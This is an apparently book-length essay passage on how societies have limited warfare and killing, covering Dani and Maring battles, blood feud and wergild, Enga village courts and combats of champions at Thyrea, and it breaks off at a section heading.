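Early on 4 June 1966, hundreds of men from the northern part of Gutelu's alliance attacked their own allies, the Wilihiman-Walalua. According to Heider's summary, they killed about 125 people in an hour, including women and children, and burned many of the compounds. Roscoe puts the toll at over 100.

Heider had left by then and learned the details when he returned in 1968. He wrote that his earlier picture of Dani war had been "not so much wrong as only half right". He now saw Dani war as a cycle with two phases. In the long "ritual" phase, alliances fought battles and raided each other to satisfy the ghosts. In the short "secular" phase, one part of an alliance turned on another over old grievances. The survivors regrouped into new alliances, which then began their own battles and raids.

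At Roscoe's upper estimate, it would take more than 300 battles to kill as many people as died in that hour. Raids at the 1961 rate would have taken nine or ten years. Alliances broke up in this way about once a decade, so by these very rough figures, the massacres killed about as many people as the raids on that frontier did in the years between them.

Roscoe's reading of the terrain makes it unlikely that the battles were a substitute for massacre that eventually failed. The ground between the Wilihiman-Walalua and the Widaia lay below river level and was covered by half a metre to a metre of water. Attackers might have crossed it at night, but a few defenders could have blocked the narrow paths home and trapped them. Neither side seems ever to have massacred the other, whether or not it wanted to. The three massacres Roscoe lists, from about 1950, 1962 and 1966, all took place along the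 sides of the valley, where the ground was firm and the forest gave cover. In at least two of them, the victims were allies of the attackers.

### Rules or swamp

Roscoe explains the restrained, orderly conduct of the battles in the same way. Large forces could meet only on two strips of higher ground, one of them about 25 metres wide, where a front line had room for six to eight men at their usual spacing. Neither side could outflank the other, and a charge would have run into ranks twenty or thirty metres deep. A losing side could walk away because its pursuers would have floundered in a swamp where only the locals knew where the sunken log bridges were. The two sides agreed on a time because otherwise one might have turned up without the other.

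Dani arrows had no feathers and flew badly, and Gardner and Heider wondered whether the Dani deliberately left them that way because they understood that better arrows would upset the balance. Roscoe replies that no people on the New Guinea mainland put feathers on war arrows, because a heavy head on a light reed flies straight enough over short distances. Gardner and Heider's own description of the arrows also suggests that the Dani were not trying to spare their enemies. The makers weakened the shaft so that the barbed tip would break off in the wound, and they bound nearly all tips with orchid fibre, which often caused infection.

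Comparison with other highland peoples supports Roscoe. About 2 Dani died for every 100 wounded in the battles of 1961. Among groups that fought on firmer ground, the figure was 4.9 for the Mae Enga, 7.6 for the Kapauku and 9.3 for the Ilaga Dani, and victors there could chase the losers home and burn their houses. Swampy terrain explains why a beaten army went home safely, which is the feature that most resembles a rule of restraint, but it doesn't explain why the Widaia returned Yonokma's body.

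The battles killed few people and settled nothing, but they let men prove their courage, and a man needed a reputation for courage to become a leader. Roscoe, following the anthropologist Paul Shankman, adds that a confederation could show how many fighters it could muster, and that the most important audience was its own allies, who could reach its villages on dry land. A poor turnout might invite an attack like the one in 1966. If so, the fighters were performing partly for third parties, as among Johnstone's eavesdropping animals. This explanation is plausible but hard to check. A police post and a negotiated peace had ended the battles on that front in 1961, so by 1966 the Wilihiman-Walalua had not displayed their strength there for years.

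The Dani dealt with quarrels among themselves by moving away, which was less destructive than fighting. After a brawl in January 1963 left one man dead, the weaker faction resettled a few kilometres away. The two groups stayed on polite terms and kept their sacred objects together. This worked because families could easily find land and company elsewhere.

### From arrows to axes among the Maring

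Among the Maring, further east in New Guinea, the mild and deadly kinds of fighting were stages of the same quarrel. Roy Rappaport's *Ritual Regulation of Environmental Relations among a New Guinea People* describes his study of one Maring group, the Tsembaga, 204 people who lived on about three square miles of mountainside in 1963. Government control had already ended their wars, so he had to rely on veterans' accounts.

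A wronged group first challenged its opponents to a "nothing fight", giving a day or two's notice. The two sides took turns clearing bush from the fighting ground and avoided meeting while they did so. They then lined up within bowshot, behind shields about five feet high. Men darted out to shoot and leapt back. Few died, and the fighting could go on for four or five days.

Rappaport thought a quarrel could end in several ways during these days. Tempers might cool, or one side might count the other's men, see that it was badly outnumbered, and leave. Many of the allies had relatives on the opposite side, and some stood in the line lamenting that brothers should not fight. In one case neutral onlookers shouted at both sides to stop and threw rocks at them. If the fighters did settle, they could resume their friendship without any elaborate ceremony.

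Others in the line would shout that they had had enough of the nothing fight. If they prevailed, both sides withdrew for at least two days to prepare for a "true fight" with axes and jabbing spears. Each group hung up a pair of sacred stones, which made its opponents formal enemies whom its members could not speak to or look in the face. The groups could still agree to a truce after that, but they could not reconcile quickly. Each group also incurred debts to its allies and ancestors that took years to repay in pigs.

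Even the true fight was usually static. The front ranks duelled from behind their shields, sometimes for weeks, while each side waited for a day when the other's allies failed to appear. In 1953 the Tsembaga's allies stayed away, and their enemies, the Kundagai, charged. They killed eighteen people, six of them women and children, equal to about 9 per cent of the Tsembaga population ten years later. The Kundagai then burned the houses, tore up the gardens and killed the grown pigs. Another group in the valley heard that its main supporters were not coming and fled before the fight. Andrew Vayda collected similar stories from Maring groups in the next valley.

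The two sides in these fights did a good deal of assessment, mostly of their allies' loyalty. That loyalty could change overnight and leave a previously safe group helpless. A stag's size doesn't change that quickly, so the result of a roaring match stays reliable for longer.

Most true fights among the Maring ended in a truce, which each side marked by planting a ritual shrub. A group was not supposed to fight with axes again until it had met its obligations to its ancestors and uprooted the shrub, which usually took ten or twelve years. The Maring expected their ancestors to punish anyone who broke the rule, so they had a form of third-party enforcement without any outside authority. Even so, groups occasionally attacked opponents whose shrub was still in the ground.

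Rappaport judged that the nothing fight was an inefficient way to prevent the true fight, and that escalation was frequent and perhaps usual. In the cases he describes, the rock-throwers and the lamenting allies both failed to prevent it. A *selection effect* may make escalation look more common than it was, because old warriors tend to remember the campaigns in which people died and are less likely to recount a quarrel that ended after three days of shouting.

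### Duels and coups

The Yanomamö, who live on both sides of the border between Venezuela and Brazil, had more levels of fighting. Napoleon Chagnon, who began working with them in the 1960s, described duels in which two men took turns punching each other on the chest, each standing still for the other's blows. Slapping the opponent's side with an open hand was more serious, followed by fighting with long clubs, and then by raids in which men tried to kill an enemy and get away unseen. The most serious form was a feast at which the hosts attacked their guests.

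Chagnon thought that the rules about giving and taking blows let men pursue a grievance without killing anyone. A man who was losing could also stop at one of the lower steps, because he could show that he was not afraid without winning. But a bad injury could move a duel up to the next step, and killing was common even with the duels. Chagnon attributed about 30 per cent of deaths among adult men to violence, though nobody knows what the figure would have been without the duels.

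On the Great Plains of North America, warriors competed for honours that did not depend on killing. Among many peoples, the greatest honour was for counting coup by touching a living enemy with the hand or a stick. Shooting a man from a distance earned much less. To rank as a chief among the Crow, a man had to count coup in this way, take an enemy's weapon, cut loose a horse tethered in an enemy camp and lead a successful war party. Warriors recited these deeds in public, where witnesses could contradict them.

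Counting coup rewarded warriors for putting themselves in danger, and mercy to the enemy was at most a by-product. Touching an armed man and riding away took more nerve than shooting him from cover. But the man who struck the coup could kill his enemy afterwards, or a companion could, so the honour gave nobody a reason to leave the enemy alive. Warriors also counted coup on the dead, and among the Cheyenne three men could claim it on the same enemy.

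Counting coup may have prevented deaths in some encounters, when a warrior used his one chance to touch an enemy instead of shooting him. But it also brought warriors within reach of men who were trying to kill them, which would tend to increase deaths. No casualty count separates the two effects. The Plains peoples fought over horses and hunting grounds and for revenge, and counting coup settled none of these conflicts. In 1873, when the custom was still practiced, a large Lakota force caught a Pawnee hunting party in Nebraska and killed scores of people, many of them women and children.

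### How deadly were small wars?

In *War Before Civilization*, Keeley (1996) attacked the view, held by many twentieth-century scholars, that war in small societies was personal and limited and that only states could kill indiscriminately. As a student, he had helped excavate a prehistoric village in California. A colleague later tabulated the burials and found that the proportion of violent deaths was at least four times that of the United States and Europe in the twentieth century. Keeley argued more generally that small societies often lost a larger share of their people to war than modern states did, though their battles looked trivial.

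The death toll matters here as a share of the population. The 125 people who died in June 1966 were about 2.5 per cent of Gutelu's alliance, and the same share of a country of 60 million would be 1.5 million people. The comparison has a weakness, because one morning's deaths can dominate a small group's record. A visitor who stays for a year or two will also probably miss such an event, which is why Heider's first impression of the Dani was too mild. Family histories that go back two generations are a better guide than a season of observation.

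Some of Keeley's critics dispute whether the deaths were caused by war. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined records of 21 mobile foraging societies and found that a lone attacker was responsible for more than half of the 148 lethal incidents. Those killings were murders and private revenge, and counting them as war makes such societies look more warlike than they were. This objection applies less to the Dani and the Maring, who were settled farmers and fought in organised groups.

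Other critics blame much of the violence that ethnographers recorded on contact with Europeans, which brought new goods, new weapons and displaced neighbours. Contact had certainly affected the Dani. A Dutch officer sent to pacify the valley in 1958 was notorious for his violence, and one of his visits to Gutelu's alliance left a warrior dead. But the massacre of about 1950 and most of the deaths in Heider's family histories came before the first mission base in the valley opened in 1954, so contact may have made Dani war worse but can hardly have created it.

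Keeley's case against the belief that such wars were harmless is therefore strong, and the Dani and Maring evidence supports it. But his case does not show that the milder forms of fighting were useless. Death rates could have been high even if nothing fights stopped, say, a third of quarrels, and nobody recorded enough quarrels from the beginning to know how many they did stop.

### Peace between groups

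Luke Glowacki, an anthropologist who has worked with herders in East Africa, has more recently asked what lets neighbouring groups stop fighting. Even when two groups may both gain from trade and safe travel, and most people in each may want peace, a few young men who raid for status or livestock can provoke revenge against everyone. A group that wants peace must be able to restrain or punish its own members, and its neighbours must believe that it will. Glowacki argues that this requires both leaders with some authority and accepted ways of settling offences. He also points out that this kind of organisation can allow a group to fight larger wars.

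Dani leaders had little authority of this kind. They could call men to a battle but could not order them to fight. Heider found only one man, Gutelu, whose influence reached across the whole alliance. Until 1961 Gutelu kept all the trophies that the alliance's warriors captured. By May of that year a leader of the Wilihiman-Walalua was keeping the trophies from the southern front himself, and five years later the northerners attacked.

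## Blood feud and payment for injuries

Many other peoples had an accepted way of settling a killing, even though their leaders had no more power than those of the Dani. The killer's relatives paid the victim's relatives, who gave up their right to revenge. The Old English word for the payment was *wergild*, or "man-price". It replaced the *blood feud*, a series of revenge killings between two groups, usually of kin.

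### How a feud limits killing

Even without payment, a feud had rules that limited the deaths. Miller (1990), in *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking*, traced the feuds of medieval Iceland to norms of honour, reciprocity and balance. The two sides kept score and took turns. After a killing, everyone knew which family owed a life and roughly which men were in danger, and women and children were normally safe. Avengers who killed three men for one gave the other side a new grievance and lost the sympathy of neighbours whose help they might need.

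Avengers could kill the murderer's brother or cousin instead of the murderer. This collective liability endangered relatives who had killed no one, but it gave them a good reason to restrain violent kin beforehand and to press for a settlement afterwards. It also prevented a killer from ending the matter by running away.

The prospect of a feud deters killing much as retaliation does in Maynard Smith and Price's model of animal fights. But after the first death, the victim's family must carry out the threat. To stop, both sides have to agree that their losses are equal, and they never will if each family thinks its own dead man was worth slightly more than the other's.

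An unknown Icelander wrote *Njal's Saga* in the late thirteenth century about events some three hundred years earlier. The wives of two friends, Njal and Gunnar, fall out at a feast and take turns sending someone to kill a man from the other's household. The husbands settle each killing with a payment. Gunnar pays 12 ounces of silver for the first victim, and Njal pays 12 for the second. The next two payments are 100 ounces each and the two after that 200 each, because the wives choose more important men. The six payments cancel out, so neither household loses any silver. The payments keep the husbands friends but give the wives no reason to stop. Much of the story may be invention, but its audience knew how settlements worked.

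### From revenge to payment

A payment can suit both families, as a bargain can suit both sides in a war, because it spares them further killing. But a family that takes money may look weak and invite more attacks, so it may want more than the other side can pay. A father in one Icelandic saga refuses a settlement for his son's death because he will not carry his son in his purse.

In the late ninth century, a law of the English king Alfred forbade a man to attack an enemy at home without first asking for justice. Even if the man had enough supporters to surround the house, he had to wait seven days. If the enemy then gave up his weapons, the man had to keep him unharmed for another thirty days and send word to the enemy's relatives.

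King Edmund set out the rest of the procedure in the 940s. The killer promised through a go-between that he would pay. The victim's relatives guaranteed his safety, and he came in person to repeat the promise and name men who would stand surety for it. The king's protection then covered the settlement, so anyone who broke the peace offended the king as well. Twenty-one days later the killer paid a first sum to the victim's closest relatives. Payments to the victim's lord and to the king followed at the same interval, and only then came the first instalment of the wergild itself. (If the accused denied the killing, the families needed proof first, which could mean an ordeal.)

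The killer's relatives helped to pay, and the victim's relatives shared what was paid. Alfred ruled that if a killer had no relatives on his father's side, his mother's kin should pay a third and his sworn associates another third. Icelandic law listed the sums that relatives as distant as fourth cousins had to pay or could expect to receive. Sharing made the price affordable. It also committed the people most likely to restart the feud to the settlement, because a man who had taken his share in public could hardly avenge the death afterwards.

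Fixed prices gave the families one thing less to quarrel about. King Æthelberht of Kent issued the earliest surviving English list in about 600. These are some of its prices:

| Injury | Payment in Kentish shillings |
|---|---|
| Death of an ordinary freeman | 100 |
| Loss of an eye | 50 |
| Loss of a foot | 50 |
| Loss of a thumb | 20 |
| Loss of an ear | 12 |
| Loss of a little finger | 11 |
| Loss of a forefinger | 9 |
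| Loss of a ring finger | 6 |
| Loss of a front tooth | 6 |
| Loss of a middle finger | 4 |
| Loss of a thumbnail | 3 |

The payments for losing the thumb and four fingers of one hand added up to 50 shillings, the same as for losing a foot. For a death, the killer owed 20 shillings at the open grave and the full price within forty days.

The price of a life depended on rank. In Wessex a commoner's wergild was 200 shillings and a nobleman's 1,200. At the livestock prices Londoners used in the tenth century, these sums were worth 50 and 300 cows. The Salic law, which the Franks wrote down in about 500, set 200 gold coins for a free Frank, 100 for a Roman landowner and 600 for a man in the king's sworn following. Another Frankish code valued a healthy ox at two of these coins, so a free Frank's life cost 100 oxen. The codes record what kings wanted people to pay, but much less evidence survives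 of what families actually paid.

### Courts without police in Iceland

An English king could threaten a family that accepted compensation and then killed anyway. From about 930 to the 1260s, Iceland had no king, police, or army. It had elaborate laws, courts, and a national assembly that met every summer, but a victim, or a dead victim's relatives, had to bring the case and enforce the judgment themselves.

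The courts' main penalty was outlawry. Under the lesser sentence, a man had to spend three years abroad. Under full outlawry he lost his property, nobody could lawfully feed or shelter him, and anyone could kill him without owing compensation. A defendant who refused to pay his victim's family faced full outlawry, which is how the acceptance condition could hold without an executive.

The threat of outlawry also encouraged people to settle out of court. *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland* treats arbitration as the most important way of settling disputes in this period. Arbitration declined after Iceland submitted to the Norwegian crown in 1262–64 and two new law codes brought in royal administration.

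A poor family might win its case and still be unable to enforce the verdict. The economist David Friedman (1979), in *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law*, thought the Icelanders had solved this problem by letting a victim transfer a claim to someone stronger, who prosecuted it and kept some or all of the proceeds. Someone who killed a weak man could therefore end up owing compensation to a powerful one. The victim might have to give up valuable property to get this help. In another saga, an old farmer whose slaves a chieftain has killed must give a rival chieftain a valuable wood before the rival will take up the case.

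Friedman also estimated that in the civil wars that ended the system, Icelanders killed one another at about the rate at which Americans committed murder in the 1970s, roughly 10 deaths a year per 100,000 people. His count relies on sagas, which may well leave out obscure victims.

Geloso and Leeson (2020), in *Are Anarcho-Capitalists Insane?*, asked whether Icelanders were poorer than Europeans who had governments. In several samples, Icelandic skeletons average between 172 and 175 centimetres, about the same as Danish ones and probably taller than English ones. In the thirteenth century, an English labourer's wage after feudal dues bought more butter and cheese than an Icelander's, but less wool and fish. Iceland's population stopped growing between 1100 and 1200, though, while those of Britain, France and Germany rose. Geloso and Leeson call their data sparse and crude, and one Icelandic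 sample has only six skeletons. They make a fair case that Iceland was not noticeably poorer. But a society can eat well and still leave many victims without redress, so their figures are weak evidence of how well the courts controlled feuds. *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* (2018) objects more broadly that modern anarchists have read their own ideas into Iceland, and that their picture differs from both the sagas and the surviving laws.

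Settlements could fail at the last moment. Later in *Njal's Saga*, Njal's sons kill a chieftain named Hoskuld, and arbitrators set the compensation at 600 ounces of silver, three times the usual sum for an important man. The money is already on the ground when Njal lays a silk robe on top as a gift. Flosi, acting for Hoskuld's family, takes the robe as a taunt. After an exchange of insults he refuses the silver, and later burns Njal and his family in their house.

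A deeper weakness was that the system depended on rivalry between chieftains. By the early thirteenth century a few families controlled most of the chieftaincies, so a farmer with a claim against one of these families could find few people strong enough to take over the claim.

### Relatives on both sides

The Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, had no kings or courts of their own when the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied them in the 1930s. A Nuer killer took refuge in the home of a ritual specialist, the leopard-skin chief, where the victim's relatives could not attack him. The chief negotiated a payment of forty or more cattle. The relatives refused at first, for the sake of their honour, and gave in when he threatened to curse them.

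In *The Peace in the Feud* (1955), a radio lecture based on this work, Max Gluckman explained why they were willing to give in. Nuer men who shared a duty of revenge did not all live in one place, and they had to marry outside their own clan. A victim's cousin might live among the killer's relatives, herd cattle with them and have a wife from their family. While the feud lasted, he could not eat with them. People in his position had strong reasons to want a settlement. Gluckman argued more generally that customs which divide people in one way unite them in another.

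Gluckman argued that divided loyalties make it harder for a dispute to spread, particularly at the most local level. Critics have sometimes read this as a claim that scattering relatives prevents conflict. Okamura rejected that reading in an exchange with Glickman over *Kinship and Credit among the Nuer*.

The narrower claim fits the evidence better. Keith and Charlotte Otterbein compared fifty societies in 1965 and found that feuds were more common where related men lived together, as Gluckman's reasoning would suggest. But Evans-Pritchard wrote that the Nuer did not believe a feud ever really ended, even after payment. Emrys Peters found that feuds among the Bedouin of eastern Libya continued between large groups that had married into each other. Maring warriors with relatives in the opposing line lamented the fight but still took part. The Mae Enga of highland New Guinea told the anthropologist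 Mervyn Meggitt that they married the people they fought.

Divided loyalties seem to lead some people to favour peace without giving them control over the decision. That control depends on who can start a fight and who can call one off, and both changed abruptly among the Enga in 1990.

### Guns and village courts among the Enga

The Enga are 400,000 to 500,000 people in about 110 tribes. The University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012) describes how they began, in about 1850, to pay pigs and other valuables to make peace with enemies. Exchange networks that developed in the same period came to involve 60,000 people, who needed peace to trade. Clans still fought, but these wars killed an average of 3.7 people each.

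Australian administrators suppressed fighting from the 1950s, but it returned shortly before Papua New Guinea's independence in 1975. A 1974 law set up village courts, in which elected local leaders apply custom, and a branch that arbitrates clan wars followed in 1982. At that time, the Enga still fought with bows and arrows. Polly Wiessner, an anthropologist who has worked with them since 1985, used to watch the fighting from a hill.

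The Enga had kept guns out of their wars to avoid carnage. In 1990 some young men began using guns against most people's wishes, and an arms race followed. Rifles came from businessmen and politicians, or through the police and army. Ambushes replaced open battles, and clans hired skilled gunmen known as "Rambos". When one elder tried to stop a fight as he had in the past, armed youths told him that his day was over.

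Wiessner and Pupu (2012), in *Toward Peace*, collected data on 501 wars and 129 customary court sessions. The wars killed 4,816 people between 1991 and 2010, about 1 per cent of the population. The annual rate was about 50 deaths per 100,000 people, around five times Friedman's rate for the Icelandic civil wars.

| Period | Average deaths per war |
|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–1995 | 19 |
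| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–2005 | 10 |
| 2006–2010 | 5 |

Firearms damaged the compensation system in at least two ways. A settlement is worth paying for only if its negotiators can make their own side stop shooting, and the elders no longer could. A war in the early 1990s also left about five times as many deaths to compensate as a war before colonial rule, and clans had a limited number of pigs to pay with.

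Culotta's *Turning from War to Peace in Papua New Guinea* (2012) reports that from about 2005 the Enga increasingly used compensation in village courts to resolve offences that might once have led to war. Science News' *In New Guinea, Peace Comes with a Price* describes a 2010 ceremony at which a killer's clan gave pigs to the victim's clan to prevent a war. About 98 per cent of cases in the customary courts ended in a compensation order, a settlement or an agreement to negotiate, while only 10 per cent of cases in the state's district courts ended in a fine or jail. In many of the other district court cases, the parties withdrew and went to the customary courts instead, or witnesses failed to appear. Magistrates could also respond faster than before because they had mobile phones and better vehicles, according to Live Science's *Old Traditions Ease Tribes' Modern Warfare*.

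Wars now stopped earlier. The share of wars that killed more than 50 people fell from 9 per cent in 1991–95 to 1 per cent in 2006–10, while the share that killed between one and five rose from 23 to 74 per cent. But the number of wars kept rising until about 2009, so some of the fall in deaths per war reflects a larger number of small wars. This raises the question of whether conflicts become more frequent when they do less harm.

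The courts don't fully explain the decline in deaths. They had existed throughout the worst years, and average deaths per war had already almost halved by 2001–05. Wiessner ranks economic exhaustion as the main cause, followed by the courts and by Christianity, which gave people a shared language for peace. Most likely, clans wanted to stop fighting, and the courts let them stop after three or four deaths without appearing weak. No similar province went through the same exhaustion without village courts, so nobody can measure the courts' separate effect.

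### Enga since 2024

In 2012 Wiessner said that there were almost no wars. She and Pupu warned that discontented young men and quarrels over mining and other resources might start a new round of wars. The calm did not last. *Leaders of PNG's Enga Province Plagued by Violence* (Blades 2026) cites Joe Barak's count of 79 violent incidents in Enga between 2018 and 2022, more than in any other highland province.

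In February 2024 gunmen ambushed and killed dozens of people near Wabag, the provincial capital. Police first reported 64 deaths (India Today NE, *64 Killed in Deadly Tribal Gun Battle in Papua New Guinea's Highlands*), but Blades puts the number at 49 or more. The fighters had M16s, AK-47s and home-made guns. Three months later a landslide drove some 1,680 people onto other groups' land. The fighting that followed was bad enough to restrict aid workers' access, according to O'Regan's *Does Extreme Rainfall Trigger Tribal Violence in PNG?* (2026).

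Enga's governor, Peter Ipatas, complained in early 2026 that tribes used to discuss whether to fight, but now young people started fights on their own. The state has responded with more force. On 2 January police raided homes in the Tsak Valley and seized rifles. Five people died, two of them women. The police said clans had been using the rifles as "hired guns", while residents accused the police of killing unarmed people.

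Mediation has become dangerous too. In April, a man died after trying to break up a fight in a village near Wabag, and his clan burned down houses in revenge before the police made arrests (EMTV, *Primary Suspect Arrested*, 2026). After new killings in the town of Laiagam in June, the authorities again urged the communities involved to stay calm (Jimal, *Enga PPC Says the Law Will Take Its Course Following Killings*, 2026).

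A court order of 26 May combined the older methods with state power. EMTV's *National Court Orders Ceasefire in Kandep* (2026) reports that a judge ordered every member of two warring clans to lay down their weapons and stop provoking each other on social media. The clans had fourteen days to reach a peace agreement. Police and soldiers were there to enforce the order, and anyone who broke it would be in contempt of court. King Edmund's settlements had also used the crown's authority to support a bargain between families.

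These reports show that the peace of 2011 has broken down in parts of the province. Determining whether the average war is again as deadly as in the early 1990s would take another count like Wiessner and Pupu's.

### Who can afford to kill

The tariffs give some support to an old objection to wergild, that it lets the rich kill the poor. A West Saxon nobleman owed the equivalent of 50 cows for killing a commoner, while a commoner owed 300 for killing a nobleman. In the Icelandic sagas, the usual price for a free man was 100 ounces of silver, but historians disagree about which ounce the sagas mean. Geloso and Leeson's figures imply that a male labourer earned about 48 grams of silver a year. The price would be seven and a half years of his wages if the sagas mean the lighter ounce, a unit of account, and 56 years if they mean the heavier one, a true weight.

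A man who could not pay compensation, and had no relatives willing to pay it for him, could be killed. Under the Salic law, a killer who had given up everything he owned and still owed money threw dust from the corners of his house over his nearest relatives, who then became liable for the remaining debt. If they could not pay either, his creditors presented him at four successive assemblies and could kill him if nobody paid what he owed.

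Still, a rich man could not simply kill someone and pay for it. The victim's relatives could often refuse the silver, as Flosi did, and a wealthy killer was as vulnerable to revenge as anyone else. The transferable claims that Friedman describes also gave some protection to victims without strong relatives. Both safeguards required someone willing to stand up to the killer, and they were weakest when he led the most powerful family in the district.

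Shared payment also creates moral hazard, because a killer whose relatives pay most of the compensation pays little of it himself. Relatives who live nearby can watch him, and King Edmund let a killer's relatives escape the feud by disowning him. Among the Enga, clans pay the compensation, and a Tsak Valley resident told Waide (2026, *PNG's Lethal Tsak Valley Raid and Deeper Crisis over Guns, Policing, Trust*) that people expect prominent men to supply their tribesmen with weapons. A young gunman may therefore not have to pay for his rifle or the compensation for those he kills. Wiessner and Pupu feared that, as Enga society grew, people would stop paying for kinsmen they hardly knew.

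A prison sentence punishes the killer himself. Jimal (2026), in *Enga Provincial Police Command Welcomes 50 Years Combine Imprisonment Against a Man*, reported that in August 2026 the Enga police welcomed sentences totalling 50 years with hard labour for a man from Laiagam who had killed two people. But prison does not in itself bring the victims' families any pigs, and Wiessner thinks the Enga see this as a serious defect of Western justice.

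## Champions fighting in place of armies

In a combat of champions, two armies tried to limit deaths in advance, whereas compensation normally settled a quarrel after someone had died. Each army picked one man or a few to fight, and the side whose men won was to get whatever the war was about. Many of the famous examples are legends, and many others opened a battle instead of replacing it. The fullest ancient account of a serious attempt describes one made in Greece in about 546 BC.

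### Three hundred against three hundred

Sparta and Argos both claimed Thyrea, a borderland that Sparta had taken from Argos. According to Herodotus's *Histories* (translated 1920), the Argives marched out to defend the land, and the two armies agreed that three hundred men from each side should fight for it. The rest of both armies would go home, so that neither could join in if it saw its own men losing.

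The six hundred fought until nightfall, when three were left: Alcenor and Chromios of Argos, and Othryades of Sparta. The two Argives thought they had won and ran home. Othryades stripped the armour from the Argive dead, carried it to his camp and stayed at his post. Both armies came the next day to learn the result. The Argives claimed victory because more of their men had survived, and the Spartans claimed it because the two Argives had run away while Othryades had stayed. The argument turned into a fight between the full armies. Many died on both sides, and Sparta won.

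Bayliss, in *The Battle of Champions*, estimates that the 597 men who died on the first day were perhaps 5 per cent of the two cities' male citizens. The contest was supposed to prevent a battle between the armies, but they fought one anyway and more men died. The cities would probably have lost fewer men by fighting that battle at the outset.

The story may not be true. Herodotus wrote about a century later and used it to explain why Spartans wore their hair long and Argives cut theirs short. Brouwers, in *The Battle of the Champions*, concedes that it may be just an amusing anecdote. But by 420 BC Argive diplomats were citing the combat as a precedent, so people in both cities evidently believed it.

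### Deciding who has won

The historian Hans van Wees, whom Brouwers quotes, concluded that the combat failed because there were "still no agreed rules for determining the winner". Counting survivors and seeing who held the field were both reasonable tests, but they produced different winners when only three of the six hundred men survived. In most battles they would have produced the same winner, since the army with more men standing usually held the field as well.

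Sending the armies home kept them from interfering, but it also meant that no witnesses were there to stop the fight when only a few men were left, or to tell the two Argives that leaving might count against them.

The Greeks later developed a clearer test of who had won. Krentz (2002), in *Fighting by the Rules*, dates it to the 460s BC, when victorious armies began regularly to put up a trophy of captured arms on the battlefield and defeated ones to ask for a truce to collect their dead. Asking for the truce meant admitting defeat, but the losers had a strong reason to ask because Greeks took the duty of burial very seriously. By that custom Sparta would have had the better claim at Thyrea, since the Argives had left their dead with Othryades. The test could still fail after a close battle. After Mantinea in 362 BC, each army handed back the other's dead as though it had won and received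 its own as though it had lost.

Van Wees's diagnosis explains how the quarrel restarted, but it doesn't show that a clear rule would have prevented the second battle. The losing city would still have had its army and wanted the land. Each side had lost about three hundred men, and two survivors against one gave neither city much advantage or much reason to think itself the weaker. Under a clear rule, the loser could have fought on only by openly breaking its word, which might have driven away allies, whereas at Thyrea both cities could fight on and claim to be defending the agreement.

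### The Argive proposal of 420 BC

After their defeat the Argives swore to keep their hair short until they recovered Thyrea, which, according to Bayliss, took them two centuries. Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (translated 1914), reports that Argive envoys went to Sparta in 420 BC to negotiate a treaty and first asked for some city or private person to arbitrate over the land. The Spartans refused to discuss it. The envoys then proposed a fifty-year truce during which either city could challenge the other to a battle for Thyrea, as on the earlier occasion. Neither could issue a challenge while either city was at war or suffering from plague, and the winners could not chase the losers across the border.

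These terms were drafted more carefully than the old ones. Neither city could issue a challenge just when the other was weak, and the limit on pursuit reduced what a defeated army could lose. But Thucydides mentions no limit on numbers and no way of deciding who had won, although he notes in his summary of the clause that both sides had claimed victory the last time. Perhaps the newer customs of trophies and burial truces made a rule for deciding the winner seem unnecessary.

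The Spartans at first thought the proposal "mere folly". They already held the land, so an agreed battle could only lose it for them. They eventually accepted because they wanted Argos as a friend badly enough to take that risk. The Argive envoys still needed approval at home, but Argos made an alliance with Athens that summer instead, and the second contest never took place.

### Who wants an equal fight

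An army that expects to win a war nine times in ten has little reason to accept an even fight between champions. With the prize and damage from the earlier example, war would be worth 70 to that army and an even contest only 50. The contest would be the better choice only if the army expected more than twice as much damage from war. Its opponent would lose on average by going to war, so it would much prefer the contest.

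Offers of single combat therefore tend to come from people who are losing. In 30 BC, Mark Antony was in Alexandria and close to defeat when he challenged Octavian, the future emperor Augustus. According to a passage of Plutarch quoted in HeritageDaily's *The Gladiatorial Eagles* (2012), Octavian replied that Antony had many ways of dying.

Armies of similar strength have more reason to agree to a fight between champions. Krentz notes that Greek armies in pitched battles were usually about the same size, because a heavily outnumbered army generally refused to fight. But even between equal armies, a contest of champions leaves out much of what wins wars, so it favors a city with a few hundred excellent soldiers over one whose advantage is numbers, money or walls.

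Before the battle of Plataea in 479 BC, a Persian herald challenged the Spartans to fight an equal number of Persians and let the result count for both armies. The Spartans did not answer, although the Greeks were probably outnumbered and the Spartans were their best infantry. They may have taken the challenge as a taunt. To accept, they would also have had to believe that the rest of the Persian army would go home if its champions lost.

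### An army that has lost only its champion

Ancient storytellers seem to have had the same doubts. In the *Iliad*, the Greeks and Trojans swear oaths that a duel between Menelaus and Paris will decide who keeps Helen. Menelaus is winning when a goddess carries Paris off, and an archer on the Trojan side soon restarts the war by shooting Menelaus. In the biblical legend of David and Goliath, Goliath proposes that the people of the losing champion become servants of the other side. When David kills him, the Philistines run away, and the Israelites chase and slaughter them. (Another biblical passage gives the credit for killing Goliath to a man named Elhanan.)

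The Roman legend of the Horatii comes closest to a success. Three Roman brothers fight three brothers from the neighbouring city of Alba Longa to decide which city will rule the other. The only survivor is a Roman, so Alba submits. But the people of Alba soon resent that three soldiers decided their city's fate, and their leader betrays Rome in its next war. Rome then destroys Alba.

The losing side has more reason to give in when its champion was also its ruler. The Russian *Primary Chronicle*, which monks compiled in the early twelfth century, describes a fight in 1022 between Mstislav, prince of Tmutarakan near the Black Sea, and Rededia, prince of the Kasogs of the Caucasus. Mstislav killed Rededia with a dagger, took his wife and two sons, and made the Kasogs pay tribute. If the account is right, the loss of their prince and the capture of his family would have made it much harder for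 the Kasogs to keep fighting.

Two rivals for the same throne have a further reason to fight in person, because killing a rival ends his claim. Álvaro II of Kongo and his brother reportedly chose single combat in the late sixteenth century to spare their followers, and Álvaro won.

But a ruler's death can also tempt the winners to break the agreement. In the early sixteenth century Mahfuz, an emir from the Muslim sultanate of Adal in the Horn of Africa, offered to fight any man in the Ethiopian army. The winner's side would be declared victorious, and both armies would then withdraw. According to the story, an Ethiopian named Gabriel Andreas killed him and threw his head at the emperor's feet. The Ethiopians charged at once, beat the leaderless army and went on to raid Adal. This is a very rapid case of Powell's problem of shifting power, since Mahfuz's death made attacking a better option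 for the Ethiopians than going home.

### Combats that opened a battle

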